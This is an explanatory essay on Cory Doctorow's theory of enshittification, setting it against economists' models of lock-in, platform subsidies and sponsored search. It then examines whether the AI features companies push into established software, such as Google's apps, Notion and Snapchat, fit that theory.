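# Enshittification and the AI features added to established software

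## How Doctorow says platforms decline

Enshittification is Cory Doctorow's name for a process in which an online platform first treats its users well, then worsens its service to them to benefit businesses that want to reach them, and finally takes value from those businesses too. Doctorow is a Canadian-born novelist, journalist and activist who has worked for more than two decades with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. He first published the idea in November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and he had social networks and online shops in mind. Since 2023, critics have also applied the word to generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, where companies have built it into search engines, office suites, operating systems, messaging apps and social feeds. People dislike some of these features for reasons that have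 little to do with the process Doctorow described.

Other people used the word "enshittification" before Doctorow. The Oxford English Dictionary records examples from 2013 onwards, and in *Dirty words are politically potent* (2024), published in his newsletter Pluralistic, Doctorow accepts that several people invented it independently. He first used it in a bad-tempered remark about the travel site Tripadvisor, and the remark amused people for less than a day. About five months later he attached the word to a theory. Doctorow's *Social Quitting* (2023), which he posted online in November 2022 and the magazine Locus printed the following January, tried to explain why people were leaving Facebook and Twitter. Another essay that November dealt with Amazon, and on 21 January 2023 he set out the three stages in Pluralistic's *Tiktok's enshittification*, which Wired reprinted. The American Dialect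 Society made "enshittification" its word of the year for 2023, and Australia's Macquarie Dictionary did the same for 2024. Doctorow published a book under that title in October 2025.

### Facebook in three stages

The theory concerns two-sided markets, in which a platform connects two groups that need each other. Facebook, for example, connects people who want to keep up with their friends to its business customers, the advertisers and publishers who want to reach those people. The platform can improve the deal for one side by making it worse for the other. Doctorow describes each stage as a different way of sharing out what economists call a surplus, which is what a user gets from the service (friends, family, customers) minus the drawbacks the user puts up with, such as advertising, surveillance and trolls. While the surplus is positive, the user will probably stay.

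Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, when MySpace was the largest social network there had been. In *My McLuhan lecture on enshittification* (Pluralistic, 2024), the text of a talk he gave in Berlin, Doctorow says Facebook offered newcomers a feed that showed only posts from people they chose to follow, and promised not to spy on them. Investors paid for this. But a better product was not enough, because everyone's friends were on MySpace. So Facebook gave users a bot that logged in to MySpace with the password they supplied, copied their waiting messages into Facebook, and carried their replies back. This let people move without losing touch with friends who stayed.

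Once users had joined Facebook, its network effect and high switching costs kept them there. A network effect means that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A switching cost is whatever a user loses in money, effort, data or contacts by moving to another service. Losing contact with other people is a much larger part of that cost than learning a new app. Someone with 200 Facebook friends can leave at any time, but cannot get them all to leave together and agree on where to go. Doctorow calls this mutual hostage-taking. The general term is lock-in, which means that switching costs keep users on a service they would otherwise leave.

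An example with invented numbers shows how much lock-in lets a company worsen its service. Suppose Facebook is worth 10 to a user, a rival would be worth 7, and the user would lose contacts worth 5 by moving. Leaving then yields only 2, so Facebook can worsen its service by up to 8 before the user would do better elsewhere. If something like the MySpace tool reduced that loss to 1, leaving would yield 6, and Facebook could worsen its service by only 4. Doctorow makes the same point without the arithmetic, and adds that Facebook later sued newcomers that offered ways to stay in touch with Facebook friends from outside.

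In the second stage, Facebook took part of the users' surplus and gave it to businesses. It offered advertisers cheap targeting based on detailed records of what users did, which its early promise had ruled out. Doctorow says the company also put serious engineering effort into stopping ad fraud, so that advertisers who paid for views reached real people. Publishers could post short excerpts with links to their own sites, and Facebook showed these to people who had never asked for them, which sent publishers many readers for free. Users lost some privacy and part of the feed they had signed up for, but they stayed because they could not leave each other. Publishers and advertisers came to depend on reaching those users, so they could not leave either.

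In the third stage, the value that had gone first to users and then to businesses went to Facebook's shareholders. Facebook showed publishers' posts to fewer people unless they included longer and longer excerpts, eventually almost the full article, and then it penalised posts that linked back to the publisher's site. Publishers ended up supplying articles for people to read inside Facebook, and they had to pay to "boost" posts to reach their own subscribers. Doctorow also blames the company for exaggerating how much its users liked video, which led media firms to spend heavily on videos that few people watched. Advertisers paid more while Facebook policed fraud less, and Doctorow accuses Facebook and Google of rigging the advertising market through an agreement known as Jedi Blue, which he calls illegal. Facebook reduced the posts users saw from people they followed to what he calls a "homeopathic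 dose", and filled the space with advertisements and boosted posts.

This account of Facebook is an advocate's reconstruction. Doctorow gives no figures in the lecture for how far the feed changed, and the speeches he attributes to Facebook are satire. NPR's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025) covered the same case and sought comment from Meta, Facebook's owner, which did not respond. Amazon responded about its own case and rejected all of it. Doctorow says Amazon's sellers lose 45 to 51 cents of every dollar to fees, but the company answered that this figure combines required fees with optional services such as logistics and advertising. The Facebook story clearly illustrates the stages but is weaker as a measure of how much anyone lost.

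Doctorow has also changed his account of how the decline ends. In January 2023 he wrote that platforms go through the three stages and then die. A company in the third stage tries to leave just enough value in the service to keep its users, but a privacy scandal or a new competitor can drive some of them away. The network effect then reverses, because each departure gives someone else a reason to leave. In *Social Quitting* he believed this was already happening to Facebook and Twitter. According to a review in the Australian journal Overland, the 2025 book instead describes the declining platform as undead, with its users trapped inside. This fits events better, since Facebook is still in business. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because a declining platform now counts in its favour whether the platform collapses or survives.

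### Twiddling

According to Doctorow, digital platforms differ from other profit-seeking intermediaries, such as shops and newspapers, in how easily they can change their terms. In *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, he uses the word "twiddling" for a platform's continual adjustment of prices, rankings and other features, separately for each user, in search of more profit. His main example is what the legal scholar Veena Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination at Uber. By Doctorow's description, a driver who turns down many jobs gets higher offers. If the driver starts accepting more of them, perhaps giving up other work to do so, the software lowers the offers again in steps too small to notice. A nineteenth-century mine owner could not have hired enough clerks to set wages this way.

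TikTok is a better documented case. In January 2023 Forbes reported, citing sources inside the company, that TikTok employees used a "heating" tool to push selected videos into millions of feeds, often to win over influencers and brands. TikTok told users that an algorithm ranked videos by what was likely to interest them. Doctorow read heating as a second-stage subsidy to creators, which the company could withdraw once they had come to rely on it. Neither viewers nor creators could see what deal they were getting. This secrecy is the part of twiddling that matters most for the theory, because people cannot easily object to terms they cannot see, or compare them with a rival's.

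### The four checks

Twiddling explains how a platform can shift value around, but not why so many services seemed to get worse within a few years of each other, since Facebook, Google and Amazon ran on computers from the beginning and some had the same people in charge throughout. In the Berlin lecture, Doctorow rejects two other explanations. One is the end of near-zero interest rates, which had given technology companies plenty of money to spend on users, but he says the decline started long before rates rose. The other is new leadership, but by his account Google got worse when its founders came back to help with its response to AI. He reasons that if many separate companies change in the same way at once, something around them has changed. He points to four checks that used to discourage bad treatment: competition, regulation, users' ability to modify a service or leave it, and the bargaining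 power of tech workers.

Companies that fear losing customers are careful about making a product worse. Doctorow thinks governments removed much of this fear by adopting the consumer welfare standard from the Reagan years onwards. Under this doctrine, courts focus on whether a dominant company measurably harms consumers, typically through higher prices, more than on its size. In a 2026 interview, Tanner Humanities Center's *Enshittification*, he traces it to the American judge Robert Bork and the Chicago School of economics, who saw a monopoly as a sign that a company was good at its job. Firms could then buy their rivals. Doctorow likes to quote a line that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, put in writing, "It is better to buy than to compete." Facebook bought Instagram when its own users were moving there, and after the purchase those who switched were still Facebook's customers.

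Doctorow argues that regulation weakened as a consequence. Five large companies can agree on what to ask of a legislature, which hundreds of small ones cannot, and with little competition they have profits to spend on lobbying. The result is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the bodies meant to police it. Most of his evidence concerns privacy. He says the US Congress last passed a broad consumer privacy law in 1988, to stop video shops from disclosing what people had rented. This leaves aside narrower statutes, such as the 1998 law on children's data. Europe has stricter rules, but Google and Facebook base their European operations in Ireland, where by his count the data protection authority deals with fewer than 20 major cases a year, compared with more than 500 in Germany.

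Users could also fix a service for themselves because of interoperability, the ability of products from different makers to work together, which lets people switch or modify a service without losing access. Doctorow imagines someone at a company proposing to make advertisements 20% more invasive to earn 2% more per user. If a fifth of users install an ad blocker in response, the company never earns anything from them again and its revenue falls by about 18%. This threat is real on the web, where roughly half of users block advertisements, but it is much weaker inside an app. Modifying an app generally requires getting round its encryption, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law of 1998, makes that a crime with a penalty of up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence. Doctorow goes further and says that no app users block advertisements, which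 overlooks blockers that filter a phone's whole internet connection. His broader point holds up better, since a newcomer who built the MySpace tool today to work on Facebook could expect legal action from the company.

The last restraint on companies was the people who build their products. For years there were more jobs for engineers than engineers, so an engineer told to make a product worse could quit and have another job by the end of the day. Companies had also recruited these workers with talk of a mission, and people who had missed family funerals to finish a product were likely to object when told to spoil it. But few belonged to a union. Their power came from scarcity, and they lost it when the layoffs came. In *Why Does Everything Online Suck Now?*, a summary of his book, Doctorow puts the number of layoffs at half a million in the United States over three years.

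The dates are a problem for this explanation. The change in antitrust doctrine and the copyright law both predate Facebook, so they can hardly explain on their own a decline that began years after its founding. Edge (2025), in *Cory Doctorow on how we lost the internet*, reported Doctorow's answer from a programmers' conference in Pittsburgh, which was that workers kept resisting for quite some time after the other checks had failed, until the mass layoffs. But he dates those layoffs from about 2023, and in the same talk he placed Google's decision to make its search results worse in about 2019. He also says that Facebook was declining well before interest rates rose in 2022. The loss of the four checks plausibly explains why companies can now get away with more than they once could, but it explains less convincingly why things went wrong when they did. Economists accept some parts of the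 theory more readily than others.

Doctorow wants to restore all four checks. He and EFF also promote two design principles that they think regulators could enforce cheaply. Under the end-to-end principle, a platform delivers information from willing senders to willing receivers, so people who follow an account see its posts, and people who search for an exact product name find that product at the top of the results. The right of exit would let people leave a platform without giving up their contacts, data or purchased media.

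### Strict and loose senses

In the strict sense, enshittification refers only to a three-stage process. A platform is good to its users, then favours business customers at their expense, then takes value from both. Doctorow gives a shorter test in Pluralistic (2024), where he says a thing is enshittified when it has become worse for its users and suppliers but they still use and supply it. In the loose sense, the word means any product or service getting worse, whatever the cause. People have applied it to supermarket self-checkouts, an airline and American democracy.

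In the introduction to his book, which the bookseller Porchlight published as *An Excerpt from Enshittification*, Doctorow insists that the word stands for an analysis, but he tells readers in a footnote that they may use it however they like. He reasons that if ten million people use it loosely and a tenth of them look up the theory, a million people will have joined a debate that used to belong to specialists. He thinks policing the word would only drive them away. A reviewer for the magazine Compact found the permission to use the word loosely jarring in a book that otherwise describes the stages meticulously.

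Doctorow's own use of the term is also inconsistent. In the Berlin lecture he applies it to HP printers that refuse other makers' ink and to Mercedes cars whose owners pay monthly for acceleration. In both cases a company is taking more from customers who have already bought the machine, but there is no second stage in which advertisers or publishers benefit. Much of the software that has acquired AI features is closer to the printer than to Facebook. A search engine serves advertisers and publishers as well as users, while a subscription word processor may have no such business customers, and if its maker raises the price, its users pay the increase. A new AI feature may also be unwelcome simply because it works badly, or because, as Doctorow argues about AI buttons, the company needed to show investors growth.

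Assessing a particular feature means finding out who was locked in, what got worse, who gained, and whether users could refuse. If people could move to a rival in an afternoon but choose to stay, lock-in is a poor explanation of why they put up with the feature. What got worse has to be something definite, such as a higher price, less accurate answers or lost privacy, because many people briefly dislike any new button. On the strict account, business customers gain first and shareholders later. If nobody seems to have gained, the company may just have made a mistake. Users might be able to refuse through a setting that really turns the feature off, a cheaper plan without it, or a move to another service, and some of these options are much harder on them than others.

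## What platform economics supports and rejects

Economists can write the effect of lock-in as a simple condition. A user stays as long as

V ≥ A − S

where V is the value of the platform to that user, A is the value of the best alternative, and S is the switching cost. If the platform is worth 100, the best alternative 80, and moving costs 30, the platform's value can fall to 50 before the user leaves. The fall from 100 to 80 uses up the platform's lead over its rival, and only the fall from 80 to 50 depends on lock-in. Someone who grumbles about a drop from 100 to 85 is still using the best product available.

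The condition describes one person deciding alone, but network effects make the group's position worse. Suppose the platform's value has fallen to 60 and the whole switching cost of 30 comes from leaving friends behind. If everyone moved together, nobody would lose any friends and each person would have 80 instead of 60. But a person who moves alone gets 50, so everyone stays, and no individual is making a mistake. This is Doctorow's mutual hostage-taking, which economists call a collective action problem.

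The trap also weakens as the service gets worse. Suppose friends are worth up to 30 to a user on either service, and a share x of them has already moved. If staying is worth 60 − 30x and moving is worth 50 + 30x, the user follows once more than a sixth of the friends have moved. If staying were worth 70 before anyone left, more than a third would have to move first. A company that lets that starting value fall to 50 risks losing everyone after a handful of departures, which gives it a reason to stop earlier.

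*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of switching costs: the labour of moving, such as converting records and testing that they work in the new system, and the difficulty of getting other people to move too. AI agents can increasingly do the labour, so lock-in that depends on it should disappear. They cannot make a user's friends switch, and they cannot export a history that the old service refuses to release. On this reasoning, a word processor should lose its lock-in sooner than a messaging app.

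### Why the generous terms end

Lock-in explains how a company can get away with worse terms, but not why the early terms were so good. A platform that connects two groups starts with neither. A ride-hailing app, for example, needs drivers to attract passengers and passengers to attract drivers. The usual solution is to offer one side very generous terms and earn the money back from the other. The side to subsidise is the one whose presence matters more to the other. If one more driver attracts passengers who earn the company $50 a week, the company can pay that driver a weekly bonus of up to $50 without losing money.

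The same arithmetic can justify ending the bonus. In a town with ten drivers, an eleventh may cut waiting times by several minutes, but in a city with thousands, one more makes almost no difference. If that extra driver now brings in $2 a week, a $50 bonus makes no sense, and the company may do better to offer discounts to passengers. Drivers who bought a car because of the early pay will feel cheated, but even a company whose drivers could easily leave would have cut the bonus. The word "abuse" fits better when the company pays drivers less than they could earn elsewhere and relies on switching costs to keep them, or when it misled them about how long the good terms would last.

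The economist Paul Krugman argues in *The General Theory of Enshittification* that this cycle does not need a second group. Any business with strong network effects does best by offering good value until it has built its customer base, then charging those customers more. Economists have long called the cheap phase penetration pricing. In Krugman's mathematical model, the price rises in a single jump, after which the number of customers stops growing but does not collapse. The model leaves out quality, so it demonstrates a price rise but only suggests that a cut in quality would work the same way. Unlike Doctorow's three stages, however, it covers companies that have no advertisers to favour.

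Krugman also offers a possible solution to the problem of dates in Doctorow's account. Internet use became nearly universal during the 2000s, which let many companies build networks of customers in the same period. One after another, they reached the point where charging more became profitable. On this view, many services got worse within a few years of each other largely because they had grown at the same time. Weaker competition and regulation could still have determined how far each company went.

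### Belleflamme's assessment

Paul Belleflamme, an economist at UCLouvain in Belgium, examined Doctorow's theory in an antitrust journal article, *Are digital platforms bound to decay?* (2025), and summarised it for general readers in *"Enshittification", Explained*. He agrees that platforms treat different groups well at different times, and that early generosity often gives way to tougher terms. He also agrees that a platform close to monopoly can abuse its position through exclusive deals, control of data, influence over technical standards and the purchase of promising rivals. Since one group of users often pays no money, he expects the abuse to show up mostly as lower quality, as when the company checks its sellers less carefully, fills feeds with advertisements, favours its own products in rankings, or collects more data while spending too little on protecting it.

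Belleflamme rejects the claim that a platform ends by taking all the value for itself. Users and businesses create that value together, so a company that drives them away has less to take. Suppose a platform's total value is 100 and the company keeps 60% of it. If it tries to keep 90% and half the users leave, each remaining user also has half as many people to deal with, so the total may fall to about 25. The company then gets 22.5 instead of 60. This objection applies more to Doctorow's slogan than to his theory, because he too says that a company in the third stage tries to leave just enough value to keep people from going.

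Belleflamme judges a platform by how its total value changes over time and how people share in it. Tougher terms can be acceptable if the early deal was good and the network is still making the service more valuable. Exploitation becomes a serious risk when the early deal was weak and the later demands are heavy. He also denies that greed generally destroys dominant platforms. Most survive in a worse but still profitable state, as in Krugman's model and Doctorow's later account, and some maintain or improve their service. Economics therefore supports decline as a strong tendency, but gives little reason to think that every platform must decline.

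### How competition can lower quality

Belleflamme disagrees with Doctorow most about competition. Doctorow's explanation centres on its loss, while Belleflamme argues that platforms can also get worse when competition is too fierce. His example is food delivery in China, where Meituan, Alibaba's Ele.me and JD.com spent billions on discounts. Customers were delighted at first, but restaurants came under pressure and riders' pay fell. Companies competing this way save money by letting service and working conditions get worse. When riders leave, deliveries slow down, customers get less from the app, and every platform can end up worse off.

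*Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization* (Chen, 2026) models how food delivery companies can sustain discounts. Meituan and Ele.me together held about 95% of the market when JD.com entered in early 2025, and the resulting price war cost an estimated 100 billion yuan in six months. In textbook predatory pricing, a company sells below cost until its rivals give up, then raises prices to recover its losses. Chen argues that these companies may never need to raise prices to recover their losses, because they earn money from the same customers in other ways. Suppose a delivery costs 10 yuan, the customer pays 8, and the company makes 3 more by lending to that customer or selling them other services. It gains 1 yuan on each order and can keep the discount indefinitely. A rival that only delivers food has to match the discount or lose the customers it needs to survive.

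Chen's evidence fits the price war better than the calmer years before it. In the model, both companies lose money on delivery, but Chen also reports that the market leaders typically made margins of 10 to 15% on it. The case is still a useful contrast to Facebook, because restaurants and riders suffered while customers did well, before any company had locked everyone in. Chen expects customers to lose eventually, because money spent on discounts is not available for innovation, but Chen derives this from the model and does not measure it.

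Competition may also fail to protect users who misjudge what a service does to them. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Addictive Platform Design*, model an established social media platform and a newcomer. Each chooses how much harmful content to show, by which they mean content that makes users feel worse but keeps them on the platform longer, where they see more advertisements. Some users take the harm into account when they choose a platform, and the rest ignore it. What competition does depends on how many users are in the careful group:

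- If few users are careful, the established platform shows as much harmful content as it can to the others. The careful ones go to the newcomer, which has to be only slightly better than nothing, so users are no better off than under a monopoly.
- If a middling share are careful and the established platform has a large advantage, competition leaves users worse off. A monopolist would moderate its content to keep the careful users. With a rival in the market, keeping them takes a deeper cut in harmful content, so the company gives up on most of them and exploits everyone else.
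- If most users are careful, the established platform wants to keep them and has to show less harmful content than a monopolist would.

This is a problem for Doctorow's right of exit, which would make it easier to leave. In the model, making it easier for a newcomer to compete cannot help users while few of them are careful, because the newcomer keeps the benefit. It can even hurt those who stay, because a platform that has lost its careful users has less reason to restrain itself. Nobody has measured how many users fall into each group on a real platform, so the model shows only that competition can backfire. The stay-or-leave condition has the same weakness, since it restrains companies only if people can tell when V has fallen.

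Other recent models link quality to how a company earns its money. In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), a company chooses the highest quality when it relies on subscriptions alone, lower quality when it combines them with advertising, and the lowest when it relies on advertising alone. Advertising makes it worthwhile to serve people who would pay little for a better product, which weakens the reason to build one. In extensions of the model, however, quality can rise with advertising revenue. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) adds that platforms can use the amount of advertising strategically in ways that push a market towards monopoly.

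*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI assistants that sell both subscriptions and advertising. If advertisers pay the same however good the assistant is, users in the lower half of the range the paper models get no quality at all. If a better assistant makes the advertising more valuable, the company has a reason to improve what those users get. The company can twiddle by adjusting quality through usage limits, the length of text the assistant can handle, or the choice of which model answers a question, so access to the newest model does not guarantee equal service. But these economic models mostly compare one business model with another, and they predict a decline only where a company changes its business model, for instance by adding advertisements to a service that people used to pay for.

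### Attention rents

Search results show more concretely how a company takes value from both sides. Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, and the University College London economists Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato developed a theory of "algorithmic attention rents." O'Reilly's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* explains that a rent, in economics, is income above the competitive rate that someone collects because of an advantage in ownership, information or power. A platform has such an advantage when people rely on its ranking to decide what to look at.

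Suppose a shop ranks products by usefulness plus w times what the seller pays, where the shop chooses w. Product A scores 90 for usefulness and its seller pays nothing. Product B scores 75 and its seller pays 10. If w is 1, A ranks first by 90 to 85. If the shop raises w to 2, B ranks first by 95 to 90. The page looks the same to shoppers, but they now tend to click on a less useful product, and A's seller must pay to recover a position it used to have for free. The shop makes money from shoppers' attention through that payment, which the seller may pass on in a higher price.

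Amazon keeps its paid and unpaid results separate, but the effect is similar. *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising* (Yu, 2024) reports that a typical desktop results page has 60 places, and that Amazon auctions about 12 of them, including most of the top ones. Amazon's advertising revenue grew from less than $3 billion in 2016 to $47 billion in 2023. According to Doctorow's *Big Tech's "attention rents"* (Pluralistic, 2023), O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato measured how many places higher an advertised product appears than in Amazon's own unpaid ranking. This measure compares what Amazon shows people with Amazon's own estimate of what they want, so it does not depend on an outsider's opinion of the products.

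*Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* (Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, 2024) argues that people cannot compare thousands of products themselves, and may keep clicking whatever is ranked first even when it is worse. This disputes the common argument that competition is only a click away, so shoppers who get poor results will scroll down or go to another shop. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) found that Amazon's sponsored results were no better in quality than the unpaid results near them, and cites earlier research in which almost half of participants could not tell the two apart.

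Yu's study complicates the case against the advertisements. Using more than a million Amazon searches from 2022, Yu found that the top sponsored products cost 16% more than comparable unpaid ones and were on average less useful to shoppers. Yu estimated that without the advertisements, shoppers would be 12.6% better off and sellers' profits would rise by 14.1% if Amazon kept its sales commission the same. But Yu also estimated that Amazon would have a reason to raise the commission by 4.7 percentage points to make up for the lost income, which would leave shoppers 4.3% and sellers 8.4% worse off than they are now. Advertisements also help new products that the unpaid ranking has not yet learned to recommend.

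Yu concludes that shoppers and sellers would both do better with fewer sponsored placements than Amazon has, though still with some. This supports the view that Amazon has taken advertising too far. It also suggests that a company stopped from taking value in one way will look for another. Yu assumes that shoppers can judge product quality, which Strauss and colleagues doubt. If they are right, the advertisements do more harm than Yu estimates.

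### What staying reveals

Defenders of the large platforms often point out that people keep using them. This argument relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want more reliably than their complaints do. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has applied it to Facebook. In a passage that Krycho quotes in *Revealed and Stated Preferences*, Thompson calls what users do "a far more powerful indicator" than what they say they want.

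Doctorow answers that the argument ignores power. By the same reasoning, he writes, someone who sells a kidney to pay the rent has revealed a preference for having only one kidney. Under the stay-or-leave condition, a person's decision to stay shows that V is at least A − S, but not whether V is greater than A. In the example above, everyone stays on a platform worth 60 when they would all rather be on one worth 80.

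Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). The students named their prices knowing that the researchers might really pay them to deactivate an account, so careless answers could cost them money. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief by the researchers, reports that TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to give it up for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The same users would have paid an average of $24 for a deactivation that covered them and all other participating students at their university. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $6. The $55 figure alone would have suggested that TikTok was making its users better off.

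The result is strong evidence that people's use of a platform does not show they are content with it, though the two measures of discontent rank the platforms differently. On the money measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off without the platform on campus. When the researchers asked directly whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The participants were also college students, who are unusually heavy users and whose friends are mostly in one place. The experiment does not show that either service had got worse, since people who fear missing out can feel trapped on a platform that is as good as it ever was.

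Doctorow's answer shows that staying with a product is weak evidence that people are content, but it doesn't show that they are unhappy. It is also weaker for products that people use on their own. When the same researchers asked students about a maps app, only 5% wanted a world without it.

### A new feature under monopoly and in a race

Suppose a company adds a feature that cuts its product's value to a user from 100 to 70. An alternative is worth 80, but switching costs 30, so the user complains and stays. If the company has no serious rival, the feature should bring in money through a higher price, more advertising or more data. The company can introduce it gradually and watch how many people leave. It has little reason to offer a real off switch if many people would use it. It is likely to keep the feature for as long as the feature pays, whatever users say, and to back down when leaving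 becomes easier.

A company racing its rivals may release the same feature before it works properly and lose money on every use, because it fears a rival will release one first or hopes to profit from those users in another market. If users can leave easily, the feature should improve or disappear fairly soon. But being able to leave doesn't protect users if every rival adds the feature at once. When the alternative's value also falls, from 80 to 60, the least a user will accept drops from 50 to 30, and users have nowhere better to go even though no single company dominates. If one company wins the race, it will probably start charging for the feature. If several companies are subsidising the feature from their other businesses, as in Chen's model, it may stay free for years.

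An unwanted button looks the same to users in either case. Better evidence is whether the feature makes money, how close together rivals released similar features, and what the company does when users find an easy way to avoid it.

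## AI buttons in Google's apps and the pressure to show growth

Critics who apply the word "enshittification" to generative AI do not all mean the same thing. *AI Virtue* (2026), an essay on how people judge knowledge produced with AI, notes that they use it for AI both as an "enabler" of decline and as its "peak example". The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Breaking Free*, which this publicly funded consumer organisation completed in February 2026 after seeing an early draft of Doctorow's book, makes three separate claims:

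- AI features make existing services worse, because companies put them where people cannot easily avoid them.
- AI-generated content makes the internet worse, because it crowds out human work and draws readers away from the sites that publish it.
- AI products will themselves get worse, because their makers lose money at today's prices and will have to recover it from users.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a person who likes ChatGPT and expects it to stay cheap may still resent an AI button in an email app. The Norwegian Consumer Council suggests that companies put AI features in front of people who don't want them because those who open one by accident still add to the number of users, which makes demand look larger and the company more valuable. Doctorow had developed this idea in May 2025 in Pluralistic's *AI and the fatfinger economy* (to "fatfinger"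 something is to press it by mistake), with Google as his main example.

### Why a company might want accidental taps

Doctorow complains that Google has replaced familiar buttons in Gmail, Google Docs and Android's messaging apps with buttons that open an AI. On Android, he says, the swipe people used for switching between apps now brings up an AI that takes several taps to dismiss. His explanation starts with the stock market.

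His first premise is that investors pay a high price for growth. The price-to-earnings ratio is a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share, and a growth stock has a high ratio because investors expect the company to grow. Suppose a company earns $5 a share. At a ratio of 40, each share costs $200. If investors decide that its growth is over and the ratio falls to 20, each share costs $100, even though the company earns as much as before. The company would then have to double its profits to bring the share price back to $200.

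A fairly small change of mind can have this effect. In a standard simplified model, a company that pays out all its profits should have a ratio of

1 / (r − g)

where r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow indefinitely. If r is 9% and g is 6.5%, the ratio is 40. If investors lower their estimate of g to 4%, it is 20.

A high share price also helps the company itself, because it can pay for things with shares. Buying a start-up for $1 billion takes 5 million shares at $200 each, but 10 million at $100. If the price fell from $200 to $100, employees who receive part of their pay in shares would lose half the value of what they hold, so they have personal reasons to keep investors optimistic.

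Doctorow next argues that a dominant company runs out of new users. Google has about 90% of the search market. He jokes that it could add many more searchers only by raising a billion children to use its products, and he calls this the strategy behind Google Classroom, its software for schools. Google can also try to earn more from the searchers it has, and he repeats his claim that it made search worse in 2019 to do this. But a new line of business is a more convincing source of growth. Technology companies have promoted the metaverse and cryptocurrency this way, and now they promote AI.

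Investors then want evidence that the new business is succeeding, so managers measure things like how often people press the AI button and how long they stay. According to Doctorow, companies tie staff bonuses to measures like these, so product teams place the button where people will hit it. He compares this to a streaming service that rewards its staff when viewers start a recommended programme. Managers know that some taps are mistakes, so they count only viewers who stay for a few seconds. The team can get round this by removing the back button, so that a viewer who spends five seconds looking for a way out counts as a success. An AI feature that is easy to open and hard to close would raise both of the measures he suggests.

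The premises about share prices are ordinary finance, and Google does tell investors how many people use its AI. In Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the Gemini app, its AI assistant, had 950 million monthly users, and that AI Mode, a conversational form of search, had passed 1 billion. User numbers have also been an internal target. 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025) mentions an earlier report that Pichai had set a goal of 500 million by the end of 2025. There is much less evidence for the premise about bonuses. Doctorow cites no document showing that Google pays anyone according to how often people tap an AI button, and he relies on what happened with Google+.

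### What Google paid for in 2011

Google launched the social network Google+ in June 2011 to compete with Facebook, and closed it to the public in 2019. Doctorow says Google's bosses tied bonuses to how much Google+ activity each division generated. This gave every team a reason to put Google+ buttons in its product, whether or not they made sense there. He adds that at some companies a bonus can be worth 90% of a year's salary or more.

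The surviving reports describe something less direct. Boulton (2011), in *Google's Page Can't Buy Social Love*, dates the memo on bonuses to 1 April and credits Business Insider with the story. Search Engine Land's *Reports* (2011) quotes what appears to be Google's own explanation for staff. The company would multiply bonuses by a number between 0.75 and 1.25, depending on how well it managed "to integrate relationships, sharing and identity across our products". An employee expecting $20,000 could receive between $15,000 and $25,000. Time's *The Facebook Fulcrum* (2011) likewise reports that everyone's bonus would depend on the whole company's performance.

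This matters for Doctorow's argument because Google had more than 20,000 employees. A team that forced a social button into its product would barely change the company-wide result, and would share any reward with everyone else. The memo also came out almost three months before Google+ launched. Google may have set targets for individual divisions later, but the memo is not evidence of that. It shows that Google's leaders were willing to use pay to push one strategic feature across all their products. Managers could put similar pressure on teams to add AI buttons, even if no one's bonus depended on how often users tapped them.

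### Investors instead of advertisers

Even if every premise is right, this process differs from the three stages because the AI buttons are meant to impress investors. It doesn't require a better deal for advertisers or other business customers, and Google may lose money each time someone presses a button, since every AI answer uses computing power. If the argument is right, the buttons will disappear when investors become interested in something else, whatever users think of them.

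Lock-in still plays a part. A person whose email address, files and phone all depend on Google is unlikely to leave over a misplaced button, so Google loses little by annoying them. The Norwegian Consumer Council extends its definition to cover such cases, saying that with connected devices and standalone services, enshittification most often means changes that benefit only the provider. Under the stricter definition, an AI button that benefits only the share price is a separate kind of bad behaviour, though it relies on the same captive users.

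Google may also have more ordinary reasons for making its AI features prominent. It may think people will like the AI once they find it, or fear that they will otherwise take their questions to ChatGPT. Doctorow accepts that companies hope to win some regular users this way, but doesn't think this is a sufficient explanation. We can't tell the motive from a button's position, because a designer with any of these motives would put it in the same place. How hard the feature is to dismiss is better evidence, because a company confident that people will want it has less need to make getting rid of it difficult.

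### How interfaces push AI features

Three design researchers in France gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions of this from 53 programs and apps over four months, beginning in September 2024, for *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025). They included only features that their makers labelled as AI, in software that had existed without generative AI. They grouped the examples by tactic and compared them with an existing catalogue of deceptive design patterns, which are interface choices that steer people towards what benefits the company.

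The simplest tactic was to give AI more space than anything else. In the note-taking app Notion, AI took up nearly a third of a toolbar. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in two toolbars, a menu bar and a pop-up tip, and again whenever someone selected text. In Google Keep, another note-taking app, the large floating button that normally performs an app's main action opened an AI feature. Holding down the power button on Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones opened Gemini, which was built in.

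Other designs got in the way of what people were already doing. In Notion, pressing the space bar could open the AI, while other commands required a slash, which people type by accident far less often. The French search engine Qwant put a large AI answer, which it called "flash", above its ordinary results, and the answer appeared long after they did. These examples come closest to Doctorow's complaint because people who didn't want the AI had to do more work than before.

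AI features were often difficult to refuse. The sports app Strava added AI comments to people's activities without a way to turn them off. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, and the researchers could only find a way to turn this off for one video at a time. Some apps offered "maybe later" where a user might have wanted to say no. On Snapchat, the AI assistant stayed at the top of the conversation list even if the user never wrote to it. According to the Norwegian Consumer Council, for a long time users had to buy a premium subscription to remove it.

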